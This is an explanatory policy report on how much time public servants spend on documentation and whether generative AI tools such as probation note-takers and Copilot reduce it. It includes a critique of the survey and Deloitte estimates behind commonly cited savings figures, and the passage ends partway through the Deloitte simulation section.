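# Administrative Burden on Public Servants and Whether Generative AI Can Reduce It

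## What counts as documentation, and how AI could shorten it

Public servants are people who work for the state, including office-based civil servants, teachers, police officers, probation officers, social workers and public health staff. All of them spend part of the working week on documentation, which is making and keeping records, such as writing notes, reports and case files, filling in forms and entering data. They also spend time on email, minutes and other basic administration. In the past few years, governments have begun giving their staff generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, hoping to shorten this work. They expect it to help frontline workers most, because these workers deal directly with the public and must record nearly every conversation.

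Generative AI is only one kind of AI used in government. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*, a study for the European Commission (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), defines it as AI that creates new text, images, audio or code, whereas older machine learning mostly sorts existing data into classes or predicts an outcome. By this definition, a program that drafts a report on an offender is generative AI, but one that estimates the same person's risk of reoffending is not. The generative tools that matter most for paperwork are general office assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which help with email, documents and meetings, and AI note-takers, which record and transcribe a conversation and draft the official note.

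### Two meanings of "administrative burden"

In political science, "administrative burden" usually refers to citizens' experience of dealing with the state, rather than public servants' work. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey's article *Administrative burden* (2015), which other scholars have cited hundreds of times, divides that experience into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Herd and Moynihan's book *Administrative Burden* (2018) explains that people have to learn which services exist and comply with rules and requirements, and that they may suffer stress, stigma or a loss of autonomy in the process.

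Here, "administrative burden" means the time staff spend on documentation and basic administration. This is separate from the burden on citizens, but the two are connected. Moynihan and colleagues point out that governments often choose, for political reasons, how much of the load falls on the individual and how much on the state. If a benefits office stops asking claimants for proof of income and has a clerk look it up instead, the citizen's burden falls and the clerk's rises. A tool that helps the clerk does not directly help the claimant, and a shorter application form may not reduce the clerk's work.

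### One record, from conversation to file

The Probation Service of England and Wales supervises people serving a sentence in the community or released from prison on licence. Suppose one of them meets a probation officer for half an hour, and they talk about a new flat, a job interview, some drinking and a missed appointment. The officer must record the meeting in nDelius, the service's case management system. Each entry combines free text with categories for the type of contact, a standard description of that type, and the outcome. The outcome field is often blank, according to the Ministry of Justice's *nDelius Contact Log Semantic Search*, a technical account of the system's search function.

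The service's *National Standards 2021* (2021) require staff to record each contact within one working day, so that they do not lose information or forget their judgements. Staff must record what happened, when and where, and keep fact separate from opinion. They must also give a colleague enough to work from, including any pending decision, such as a recall to prison. Officers must put information they are not allowed to disclose in a confidential section or log it as sensitive, and in some cases they must also update a separate police-run database.

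Public servants often write their notes after the last appointment of the day or the next morning. The Ministry of Justice's *Speech AI* page quotes an officer who saw ten people in one day and, using an AI note-taker, finished every note before going home for the first time, at eight in the evening. Without it, the officer would have spent the following morning catching up. The ministry chose the quotation to promote a pilot, so it doesn't show how much time the tool typically saves, but it does show when officers may be writing their notes.

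Some documentation also happens during the meeting. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, in *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, describes staff as taking part in the conversation and documenting it at the same time. This overlap complicates any measurement, because a tool that takes the notes lets the officer pay more attention but doesn't shorten a half-hour meeting.

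Justice Transcribe, the note-taker that the ministry built for probation, changes the sequence. Speech recognition software first turns the audio into text. The transcript is of limited use by itself, since half an hour of talk runs to several thousand words, more than colleagues want to read. A large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, then condenses the transcript into a structured record. Minute, the incubator's own tool for councils and central government, also uses speech recognition followed by a language model. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes similar products in English social care, where dozens of councils are trying out tools that write up assessment meetings in standardised templates.

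A language model that has the transcript can also suggest entries for the record's fields, such as the contact type, the outcome or the date of the next appointment. *Transcribing trust*, a project description from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, notes that some tools already produce documents in the format that existing public-sector systems use. But unless the note-taker is connected to the case management system, the officer still has to copy the text across and pick the categories by hand.

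The officer still has to record what a microphone does not pick up, such as the man looking at the floor when the flat was mentioned, or pausing for a long time. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, asks whether notes will come to consist only of what people said aloud. The officer also has to decide what such details mean for the risk the person poses, mark that judgement as opinion, and check the draft for mistakes, because language models sometimes invent content. For a related tool that drafts notes towards pre-sentence reports, the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* says that practitioners are to review and refine the draft.

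The line between clerical and professional work is less clear than this list suggests. Deciding what to record from a conversation takes judgement, and a summarising model makes the first selection. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, questions the assumption that less note-taking means better relationships, because writing by hand may itself keep an officer engaged with the person they are meeting. It also warns that careful checking can leave the user with more administration than before.

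### A formula for the time saved

How much of a working week could such a tool give back? Three quantities decide it:

**share of working time saved = share spent on documentation × share of that documentation done with the tool × net proportion of time saved on it**

The net saving is the time saved in writing minus the time spent prompting, checking and correcting. In a hypothetical case, a note takes 20 minutes to write by hand. With the tool, the officer spends 2 minutes setting up the recording and requesting a draft, 7 minutes reading the draft and 3 minutes correcting it, for a total of 12 minutes. The net saving is 8 minutes, or 40 percent. If the reading took 20 minutes, the total would be 25 minutes, which is 25 percent longer than writing the note by hand.

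The next table applies the formula to a 37-hour week. All the inputs are invented.

| Share of time on documentation | Share of it done with the tool | Net time saving | Share of week saved | Time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 40% | 2.4% | about 53 minutes |
| 30% | 60% | 40% | 7.2% | about 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 1.2% | about 27 minutes |
| 30% | 60% | −25% | −4.5% | about 1 hour 40 minutes lost |

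Because the factors are multiplied, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. The first two rows differ only in the documentation share, and raising it from 10 to 30 percent triples the time saved. The 30 percent figure is also cited for public servants in general, so its accuracy matters a great deal. The third row also assumes 30 percent but saves less than the first, because staff use the tool for little of their paperwork and save little time when they do. Even a tool that did all documentation instantly could save no more than the documentation share, which is 3 hours 42 minutes a week at 10 percent and a little over 11 hours at 30 percent.

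The three factors have to describe the same documentation, but often they do not. If meeting notes take up a third of someone's paperwork time and a tool halves the time spent on them, total paperwork time falls by only a sixth. Savings given in minutes also have to be converted into proportions, which requires knowing how long the task took before. For example, the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) multiplies 1.2 million meetings by an assumed saving of ten minutes each, a calculation the ministry labels illustrative.

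Researchers and governments disagree about every factor in the formula. To measure the first, the share of time spent on documentation, some ask staff to estimate their paperwork. Others use a time diary, in which people record what they did in each short interval of a day, or a workload study, which times or logs the tasks of one service to work out how many staff it needs. The share also grows if email counts as documentation. The second factor comes from exposure estimates, which score tasks by whether AI could support them, though actual use may fall well short of that. The third usually comes from trials, many of which rely on self-reported time savings, while others use a log, a stopwatch or a comparison group.

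Even an exact answer would not settle what the saved time is worth to the employer or whose time to count. An extra hour that a probation officer spends on another home visit may well be worth having, but it is not a cashable saving because it doesn't lower spending. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a trial in which Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, used language models to write witness statements. The officers who took the statements had less work, but the disclosure officer and the Crown Prosecution Service had more because they had to disclose every version of each statement. Applying the formula only to the officers who took the statements would show a saving, even though the justice system as a whole may not have saved time.

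### How widely public servants use generative AI

The broadest recent evidence on AI use comes from *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), which reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in the United Kingdom, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain). Respondents came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and received about £1.20 for a questionnaire that took about seven minutes. About a third worked in education and a fifth in healthcare, and 63 percent described their role as frontline.

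The sample does not represent the public workforce of any of these countries. People who earn money from online surveys are probably more at ease with digital tools than the average nurse or police officer, the questionnaire was in English everywhere, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match the real workforce. The French sample had only 59 people. Age is a particular problem for comparisons between regions, because the regional samples differ greatly in age, and 77 percent of respondents under 30 had used generative AI at work, compared with 56 percent of those over 60.

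| Region | Respondents | Under 30 | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 845 | 52% | 84% | just over 50% |
| United States | 950 | 19% | 70% | 32% |
| EU (seven countries) | 568 | 41% | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 999 | 12% | 55% | 36% |

Some of South Africa's lead therefore comes from having more young respondents. The British figure is easier to interpret because the same research group had found 22 percent in 2023, and a rise that large is hard to explain by sampling alone. Frontline workers report more use than other staff, 71 percent against 64, but Esnaashari and colleagues describe the difference as not significant in their results and then treat it as a finding in their discussion.

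People use the tools mainly for documentation. Over 70 percent use generative AI to write emails, and more than half use it to read, review and edit documents or to write and review reports. Direct work with the public is the least common use in every profession. Staff in social welfare and housing use generative AI least, at 49 percent, but report high use for meeting minutes, the task that note-takers address. Most users in the survey felt more productive, though some said their employers now expected more of them.

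None of these percentages can be the formula's second factor, because they count people and the formula needs a share of documentation time. The 55 percent in Britain includes someone who asked ChatGPT to polish a single email in 2024 and never used it again. Data on frequency helps a little. Half of South African users use generative AI daily, compared with between 20 and 35 percent of users in the other three regions, but a daily user may still use it for only one email a day.

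In every region, more people use AI than say their employer has adopted it. In the EU, 74 percent use AI of some kind, while 19 percent report adoption by their employer. Esnaashari and colleagues understate this gap in their headline comparison, which sets the 19 percent against the 65 percent who use generative AI. Among EU education staff, the figures were 86 and 22 percent. ChatGPT was the most common tool, ahead of Copilot and Google's Gemini. Mikalef and colleagues also found what they call "shadow AI" in their interviews and case studies of European administrations, where employees switch between official and outside tools depending on which is handier for the task.

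A teacher can use a consumer chatbot on their own initiative to draft a letter to parents, but a probation officer who pasted in notes from a supervision meeting would be giving an outside company confidential details about a convicted person. Frontline workers therefore largely cannot use AI for the records that take them so long until their employer provides a secure tool, which in probation happened only after the survey. The Ministry of Justice says staff used Justice Transcribe to summarise more than 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and mid-September 2026, and it has extended the tool to over 12,000 probation officers.

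## Three answers to whether AI can reduce the burden

British ministers gave Justice Transcribe to thousands of probation officers because they believe paperwork takes up much of the week and AI can now do a good part of it. Auditors and MPs doubt the minutes saved add up to much. Some researchers who study government work object for a different reason. They argue that a record may be unnecessary however quickly it is produced, and that the officer may have gained something by writing it.

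### The burden is large and AI can remove much of it

The argument for AI starts with how much of public servants' work is text. They write up conversations, summarise documents and answer email, and large language models are good at all of these. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, estimate that AI could support 41 percent of public sector work, and the consultancy Deloitte has calculated how many hours automation could free. Governments also employ so many people that saving each of them a little time would add up to a very large total.

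Even critics of AI accept that staff shortages strengthen the argument. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a mostly critical report from an American think tank, describes state and local governments that had twice as many vacancies as hires in November 2023. Idaho's head of human resources told the *New York Times* that she was looking for ways to provide services with fewer people and expected technology to fill many of the gaps. If nobody applies for a job, the records that AI could have drafted may be written late or not at all.

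British ministers told Parliament in June 2025 that AI tools were "liberating civil servants from repetitive administrative tasks". They rely heavily on a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot that the Government Digital Service ran with 20,000 civil servants between September and December 2024. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, described the results as "so spectacular" in a speech at CityWeek. He said each person saved 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year, and that these were only the first "baby steps".

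Microsoft presented the saving as equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year. That number follows if 20,000 people each save 13 days and a working year has 230 days. The equivalence holds only if an employer can do as much with 26 minutes from each of 17 people as with a whole day from one.

Supporters have reasons beyond that trial to think AI can reduce the burden. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a note-taker built for one service can match that service's records more closely than a general office assistant can. If the early tools saved even a few minutes, supporters can reasonably expect later ones to save more.

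Some promises about AI assume that staff will use the time it saves to provide a better service, while others depend on needing fewer staff, and the same hour cannot count towards both. The Ministry of Justice says that Justice Transcribe lets probation officers spend more time on rehabilitative work, and Microsoft's *How AI is putting the humanity back into UK public services* also suggests that staff could spend the time on citizens. Other promises depend on reducing staff numbers. Before a speech in March 2025, The Independent's *Starmer vows to fight 'flabby state' with root and branch reform* reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, would say that jobs should not exist if AI or computers could do them better. *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the government also expects efficiency savings of £45 billion a year from AI and digital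 transformation together.

Several of the organisations making this case have an interest in it. Microsoft sells Copilot, which the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) describes as the main approved AI tool in UK central government. Deloitte sells governments advice on technology. The Government Digital Service, which ran the trial, belongs to the department that leads the government's policy on AI. Their figures may be right, but Parliament has good reason to ask how the organisations produced them.

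### The savings are small or unproven

Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, asked the civil service's chief operating officer how officials had calculated the 26 minutes. In his letter, *AI efficiencies* (2026), he called the figure "curiously specific". Since government information systems are poor, he presumed that users had estimated their own savings and officials had averaged the answers. He also asked whether the analysis had left out any tasks or groups of staff.

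Both presumptions matter. People may remember how quickly a page of text appeared and forget the ten minutes they spent fixing it. An average saving of 26 minutes could mean that everyone saves 26 minutes, or that a quarter of staff save an hour and 44 minutes while the rest save nothing. In the second case, buying a licence for everybody would waste most of the money.

Poor information systems also weaken the sceptics' case. If departments do not know how long tasks took before AI, ministers cannot prove that it saved time, but the lack of proof does not show that staff saved none.

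The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, has a broader doubt that would remain even if the 26-minute figure were right. Its guide says that promises of large organisational savings are "not yet borne out by real world experience", in government or in business. It gives two reasons. First, most work involves several people in turn. If a briefing takes two hours to draft and then waits four days for approval, halving the drafting time gets it to the minister only one hour sooner. Second, small savings, such as two minutes on each of 13 emails, rarely combine into a usable block of time, even when they total 26 minutes.

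This second reason applies better to email than to case notes. If a probation officer writes up ten meetings in a row at the end of the day and a note-taker saves eight minutes on each, the officer gets back 80 minutes in one block. The auditors also accept that AI can speed up individual activities, but they doubt that this leads to substantial financial savings for an organisation. Their doubt doesn't apply to a minister who promises only that officers will have more time for the people they supervise.

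The tools also cost money. In his letter, Clifton-Brown lists licences, training, maintenance, and new staff and infrastructure for cyber security, and asks whether the benefits would outweigh these costs. When his committee published *Smarter delivery of public services* (2025), he had already said that the government could not expect staff to become "magically more productive" because it had bought AI platforms, as City AM reported in *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens*. He argued that staff need training to use them well, and in April 2025 only 5.5 percent of civil servants had digital expertise. Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* (2026) reports that Gareth Davies, who heads the National Audit Office, has also urged departments to be open about costs if they want the productivity gains from AI.

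AI can also create work. The National Audit Office warns that automated tools outside government may generate surges of online submissions, many of them repetitive or of poor quality. A claimant who once wrote half a page to dispute a decision can now send ten pages in the same time, and a clerk in the benefits office has to deal with them. The clerk's own AI tool may summarise them quickly and still leave the clerk no better off than before chatbots existed. A trial that compares how fast staff work with and without AI would miss this, because both groups would receive the extra submissions.

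Ministers have not always had estimates of the time AI would save. In *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sackman (2026) said the Ministry of Justice had published no estimate of the time AI transcription of court hearings would save. Three months later David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, said AI would save "thousands of days" of staff time across the ministry, according to a *Civil Service World* report (2026). That may well be true, but the saving could still be small. Five thousand days, shared among just the 12,000 probation officers who have Justice Transcribe, would be about three hours each.

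### Faster writing is the wrong target

Suppose a tool cuts the time to complete a form from ten minutes to three. If nobody ever reads the form, those three minutes are still wasted, and abolishing the form would save all ten. But if the officer works out what to do about the case while writing, some of the seven minutes saved were useful work. Someone should find out what the form is for before making it faster to complete.

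Pérez (2022), in *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration*, traces most research on red tape back to a 1993 definition by Barry Bozeman. Bozeman defined red tape as rules that remain in force and take effort to follow but do nothing for their intended purpose. Some of these rules are "born bad", meaning they never had a legitimate purpose, while others are "good rules gone bad", which had one and lost it.

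Romeo (2026), the head of the British civil service, described a rule of this sort in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*. When she started work in 2000, her office had a meeting table and six chairs with arms. The facilities team then discovered that she was one grade lower than they had thought, and by the next evening they had replaced the chairs with four that had no arms. She said that probably nobody had intended staff to spend their time moving furniture, but rules designed for something else had produced that result. An AI tool could have drafted the furniture request in seconds, but staff would still have had to move the chairs.

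Few official records are plainly pointless. Probation officers often leave the outcome field in nDelius blank, for example, perhaps because it has no use, or perhaps because they are skipping something a colleague will need. A language model could fill it in every time, but that would only hide the question of whether anyone needs it. Pérez notes that Bozeman later came to think a rule can be useful in some parts and harmful in others. This also applies to case records, since a service might need the free text but not half of the categories.

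Herbert Kaufman, an American political scientist, explained that so much paperwork survives because a requirement that wastes one person's time often protects someone else. His *Red Tape* (2015), a reissue of his 1977 book, is widely recognised as a foundational study, according to Holzer in *A Classic Revisited*. Kaufman concedes most of the usual complaints about red tape. It is slow and expensive, it is often out of date, and it takes little account of local conditions. But the same rules keep tainted food out of the shops, protect workers from unfair treatment, and guarantee help to disabled people, children and victims of disasters.

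This applies to staff paperwork as much as to the forms that citizens fill in. A probation officer who has to record every contact within one working day may find the deadline a nuisance, but a colleague who must decide the next morning whether to recall someone to prison depends on it. The person who writes a record is often not the person it helps, so a government that asked only the writers which records to drop would probably drop too many, while one that asked only the readers might drop none. Bozeman has a separate category, stakeholder red tape, for rules that serve nothing a particular group values, so the same form can be red tape to the officer but not to the court.

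The other half of the argument is that staff should go on making some records themselves. Researchers for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the probation inspectorate have already raised part of this, asking whether AI notes will leave out what nobody said aloud and whether writing by hand keeps an officer engaged. Shorey argues more broadly that AI seldom does the whole of a government worker's task, so staff have to do what it leaves out and correct what it gets wrong. Their employers then tell them to check its output thoroughly. Shorey cites Ben Green, an information scholar, who argues that such instructions shift responsibility for the technology from the companies that make it and the institutions that buy it to the individual worker.

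She also argues that doing the work teaches public servants things they need to know to judge the result. New Hampshire, for example, has explored using chatbots to question people in disputed unemployment claims and turn their answers into summaries for human reviewers. A reviewer can overrule a summary, but has little basis for doing so without having spoken to the claimant. Even taking minutes requires this kind of judgement, because a municipal clerk decides which remarks belong in the public record and which were private, while a recorder picks up everything.

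How far this applies to note-takers is debatable. A probation officer who uses Justice Transcribe still holds the conversation, sees the person's body language, and can notice errors in the draft. Much more context is lost when a chatbot conducts the interview. A note-taker may remove the ten minutes the officer would have spent going back over the meeting afterwards, but Shorey's examples do not show how much that review matters.

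Her evidence comes from news reports, research, government documents and private conversations about American state and local administrators. She did not measure anyone's working time. Her most striking case is Indiana, which replaced caseworkers' interviews with online forms and an inexperienced call centre. Benefit refusals rose by 50 percent, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes. But Indiana did this before generative AI existed, and it took experienced staff out of the process, so the case is quite different from a department that keeps its caseworkers and gives them a drafting tool.

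Efforts to remove requirements also have a poor record. In the 1970s President Gerald Ford ordered US departments to cut the number of their reports by 10 percent. The Cato Institute's *Taming paperwork tiger* recounts that agencies merged two or three reports into one, so the number of reports fell but the burden rose. Hill (2026), in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall*, describes British civil servants as weary after years of talk about reforms that never happened. Supporters of AI can fairly reply that AI tools can be introduced sooner. The Ministry of Justice gave 12,000 officers an AI note-taker within about a year, and officers who have notes to write now cannot wait for the case management system to be redesigned.

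### Where the answers are compatible

Much of the disagreement arises because people are addressing different claims. AI may shorten a probation officer's notes without lowering the ministry's spending, and some of those notes may still be unnecessary. Many of the people quoted above accept more than one of these points. Shorey says that handing tedious tasks to AI "could have real benefits" for overstretched staff. *Structure over speed*, an article published by the FDA, a British civil servants' union, accepts that data entry and form processing are highly open to automation but warns of gaps in oversight. The European Commission's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026) reports that European public servants interviewed for the study by Mikalef and colleagues valued generative AI as an assistant but also worried about relying on it too much and losing skills.

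Some officials want to both use AI and cut requirements. In *Remaking the state* (2026), a speech from the last weeks of the Starmer government, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister praised a technologist who had worked alongside staff at Wandsworth prison and built AI tools that freed hours of officers' time. He also described Project RESET, which raised the amounts departments could spend without central approval. One commercial checkpoint had examined about 120 cases a quarter, around half of which needed a minister's approval, and he said the number had since fallen to zero. He was assessing his own programme, but a count of approvals is easier to check than an estimate of minutes saved. Removing approvals also addresses the auditors' point about briefings that wait for a signature, which faster drafting does not.

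Eleanor Murray, who leads the National Audit Office's work on productivity, takes a similar view in the office's *Delivering more productive public services*. She says that automating inefficient processes and streamlining approvals can free up capacity, provided that whoever introduces the technology understands the service and has reliable data. She also wants public bodies to stop or reshape low-value work. Hill notes that the Cabinet Secretary's published objectives now include adopting AI and simplifying the state.

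The two remedies overlap, however, so their combined savings are less than the sum of the two. The hypothetical officer from earlier spends 30 percent of a 37-hour week on documentation, and a tool saves about 2 hours 40 minutes of that time. Abolishing a quarter of the documentation saves about 2 hours 46 minutes without any software. Doing both saves about 4 hours 46 minutes, 40 minutes less than the sum, because the tool has less documentation left to speed up.

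They can also work against each other. A manager who knows that a form takes every officer ten minutes has a reason to get rid of it, but that reason is weaker if AI fills the form in. The manager may even add a form, since it now seems to take no time. Some workers in the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues already said their employers expected more of them because of AI. The order therefore matters. A service that reviews its records first will automate only those it has decided to keep. If it starts with the tool, it gets relief sooner but may never do the review.

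### Five questions that divide them

The rest of the disagreement is largely about facts, and it comes down to five questions.

1. How much time does documentation take? The case for AI needs a high figure. Those who regard some records as professional work would also ask how much of the total is really a burden. An hour spent thinking through a risk assessment and an hour spent retyping an address both count as documentation.

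2. How much of it can AI do? Supporters tend to start from what the technology could do, and auditors from what departments have actually done with it.

3. What did the trials measure? Users' estimates, timed tasks and a department's output can all point in different directions. If users report large savings and a stopwatch finds small ones, Clifton-Brown's suspicion is justified. If the stopwatch agrees with the users and output still does not rise, the auditors' explanation becomes more likely.

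4. What does checking cost? An officer who signs a record is answerable for it, however good the model that drafted it. Staff can always increase the apparent saving by checking less, so a figure for time saved means little without some measure of the mistakes they let through.

5. Where does the time go? Staff might spend it with the public, take on more cases, or fill in whatever new forms their managers think of. The employer might cut posts. Some of the time may never have belonged to the employer in the first place: a probation officer who finishes at six instead of eight has gained two hours, but if those hours were unpaid, the ministry's budget stays the same.

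## Where the 30 percent figure comes from

The case for AI is much stronger if documentation takes up 30 percent of the working week than if it takes up 10. In the Alan Turing Institute paper *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector*, Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) wrote that the average civil servant "spends up to 30% of their time" on documentation and "other basic administrative tasks". They gave the figure as background and cited a 2017 study by two researchers at Deloitte. It did not come from their own survey, which found 22 percent of British public service professionals using generative AI.

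In Deloitte's *How much time and money can AI save government?*, Viechnicki and Eggers estimated that documenting and recording information takes 10 percent of working hours, both among US federal civilian staff and in the government of one Midwestern state. They used 30 percent for the share of all working time that AI might free within five to seven years.

Deloitte's 30 percent is the share of the week saved across all kinds of work, including moving objects, so it would be the result of the formula for time saved. Bright and colleagues' 30 percent is the share of time spent on documentation, which would be an input to that formula. The estimated saving triples if that input is set to 30 percent when the source supports 10 percent.

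Any explanation of the mismatch is conjecture. Someone may have misremembered Deloitte's headline about the time AI could free as a claim about the time paperwork takes. The words "up to" fit this explanation, because they are natural for a best-case saving but odd for an average. Or someone may have added Deloitte's 10 percent for documentation to its estimate that about 20 percent of time goes on "supplemental" tasks, which would explain the phrase about other basic administration.

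Adding the two figures would be a mistake because supplemental tasks are not a category of administration. Deloitte used O*NET, a US occupational database. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* defines a task as core if at least 67 percent of workers in the occupation call it relevant and they rate its importance at 3 or more out of 5. Every other task is supplemental. A difficult procedure that only half of surgeons perform would therefore be supplemental, while a nurse's record-keeping could easily be core. Some documentation is probably supplemental too, so the sum would count it twice.

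Deloitte's publicity may have added to the confusion. In *What the Future of Artificial Intelligence in Government Could Look Like*, an article adapted from the study, Eggers and Viechnicki wrote that tasks such as data entry and documentation take 10 to 20 percent of federal employees' time, and repeated that AI could free 30 percent of employees' time. A reader could easily mix up the two figures, although the paperwork estimate is at most 20 percent.

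### How Deloitte arrived at 10 percent

Viechnicki and Eggers of Deloitte combined staff lists with O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about a thousand occupations into more than 19,000 tasks. Its task information comes largely from questionnaires that workers in each occupation fill in. Nobody at Deloitte timed government workers or asked them how long their paperwork took.

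In an independent review, _The O*NET content model_, Handel (2016) judged O*NET's sampling a significant improvement even on standard household surveys. O*NET staff choose employers at random, and the employers pass questionnaires to randomly chosen workers in the relevant jobs. Handel estimated informally that each question had an average of 39 respondents per occupation. He also criticised many questions as vague, including one in which workers rate their documentation against that of a crime scene investigation. That criticism does not affect the 10 percent figure, because Deloitte used a separate set of answers about specific tasks.

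In those answers, workers say how often they do a task, but not how long it takes. O*NET's *Task Ratings* lists three scales for tasks: importance, relevance and frequency. Viechnicki and Eggers nevertheless describe the survey as asking people to estimate the time they spend, and then convert the frequency answers into hours.

They count a daily task as 260 hours a year, a weekly one as 52, a monthly one as 12 and a yearly one as 1. A task done more than once a day counts as 520 hours, and an hourly one as 1,043, about half of a full-time year. For each task, they average these values, weighted by the share of workers who chose each answer. If half the workers in an occupation do a task daily and half do it weekly, the task counts as 156 hours.

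A year has about 260 working days, 52 weeks and 12 months, so the conversion in effect assumes that a task takes an hour each time someone does it. This overstates the time spent on short, frequent tasks and understates the time spent on long, occasional ones.

| Task | How often | Time on each occasion | Actual hours a year | Hours under Deloitte's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging a phone call | Six times a day | 3 minutes | 78 | 520 |
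| Writing a court report | Twice a week | 3 hours | 312 | 52 |

The reports actually take four times as long as the phone logs, but the conversion gives the phone logs ten times as many hours as the reports. Both tasks are documentation, so the method could overestimate or underestimate the total, depending on the mix of short entries and long reports.

Deloitte also simplified the survey's answers. O*NET's *Task Categories* shows that workers could choose "More than weekly" or "More than monthly", which Deloitte relabelled "Weekly" and "Monthly". Someone who writes a report four times a week would presumably choose "More than weekly", and the task would count as 52 hours a year. If they wrote one every workday, it would count as 260 hours, five times as many, even though they wrote only one more report a week.

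### The hours that did not fit into a year

Viechnicki and Eggers multiplied each occupation's hours by the number of government staff in it, then multiplied federal hours by 0.45 and state hours by 0.25. They do not explain how they chose these scale factors, but their totals suggest that the unscaled hours were too high. They report 4.3 billion working hours a year for 2.067 million federal employees, and 108 million for 58,837 state employees. If these totals are after scaling, the unscaled hours came to about 4,600 a year for each federal employee and 7,300 for each state employee.

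Deloitte counts 2,080 hours in a full-time year, but the state figure implies that the average employee works 20 hours a day, every day of the year. This could happen if each task is assumed to take an hour. An occupation in the database has about 17 tasks on average, so a worker who does each of them once a day would have a 17-hour day.

The scale factors do not change the 10 percent, because they cut documentation and all other federal hours by the same proportion. But Deloitte apparently had to discard more than half of the federal hours and three quarters of the state hours, which is a good reason to doubt the conversion. Scaling would correct the error only if the conversion had exaggerated every kind of task equally, and it would not have done so for tasks as different in length as a three-minute phone log and a three-hour report.

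A single factor for a whole workforce also gives individual occupations the wrong total hours. If O*NET lists 30 tasks for one job and 10 for another, the first can get three times as many hours per person only because its description is more detailed. Jobs with more detailed descriptions then count for more in the government-wide average.

Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, tried to supply the missing durations. They first asked a language model for the durations directly, but the answers added up to more time than people work, much as Deloitte's did. They then kept O*NET's frequencies and asked GPT-5.2 to compare every pair of tasks within each occupation and choose which takes longer on a single occasion. From these comparisons, they calculated durations that fitted the resulting order as closely as possible and made each occupation's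 tasks add up to seven hours a day.

Their results are evidence against using frequency as a substitute for time. When they ranked each occupation's tasks by frequency and by estimated time, the two rankings had a statistically significant correlation in only 131 of 876 occupations. The average correlation in those 131 was −0.317, so the tasks people did most often tended to take up less of the day. This is a direct problem for Deloitte's conversion, which assigns more hours to tasks people do more often.

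Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that quick transactions, such as updating a record or processing a claim, take little time overall, while in several analytical jobs one or two research, drafting or modelling tasks fill much of the day. If government work is similar, Deloitte probably overstated the time spent on short database entries and may have understated the time spent on long reports.

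These are still estimates, since nobody timed the workers. To check the language model's ordering, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked 52 workers in five occupations, including lawyers and secretaries, which of their tasks took longer. The correlations between the workers' combined order and the calculated order ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, about the same as between a typical individual worker's order and the combined one. This supports the order of the durations, but not the exact minutes. The finding about frequency is therefore better evidence against Deloitte's method than for any particular replacement for the 10 percent figure.

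### Whose paperwork the 10 percent describes

The task data behind Deloitte's 10 percent figure come from the US workforce as a whole, although Deloitte presents the figure as a fact about government. Viechnicki and Eggers matched each government job to an O*NET occupation and assumed that its holders do what others in that occupation do. They therefore counted the same paperwork for a nurse in a federal hospital as for the average American nurse. If government rules require more records than private employers do, the calculation leaves out the extra paperwork that people complain about.

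O*NET does not release individual answers, as Handel points out, so researchers cannot separate government nurses from other nurses. They also cannot add up one person's tasks to see whether they fit into a working day. The first problem is smaller for jobs that exist mainly in government, such as corrections officers, the largest group in the state Deloitte studied.

The average also depends on the mix of jobs. The largest federal groups were administration and programme officers, IT managers and nurses, but the workforce also included gardeners, cooks and nearly 13,000 custodial workers. An average of 10 percent across all of them could hide a share of 30 percent or more among caseworkers. The study also left out local government, which employs most American teachers and police officers. Bright and colleagues applied an American estimate to British civil servants, a group that does not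 normally include teachers, nurses or police and so differs from Deloitte's in occupation as well as country.

### How Deloitte arrived at a 30 percent saving

The saving comes from a simulation with three levels of investment in AI. For each level, Viechnicki and Eggers assumed a typical reduction in the time a task takes, then adjusted it for each task. If an occupation requires social intelligence, creative intelligence, or skilled perception and handling of objects, they set the expected saving on its tasks to zero. For all other tasks, they divided the assumed reduction by the task's importance, so the expected saving was larger for less important tasks. They then drew a random change for each task from a bell curve centered on the adjusted figure, and averaged ten runs.

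| Investment | Assumed reduction | Source of the assumption | Federal hours saved | State hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | Low end of savings from process automation | 2.23% | 3.94% |
| Medium | 100% | Back-office projects using robotic process automation | 14.63% | 13.93% |
| High | 200% | Automated testing of silicon wafers | 27.86% | 30.84% |

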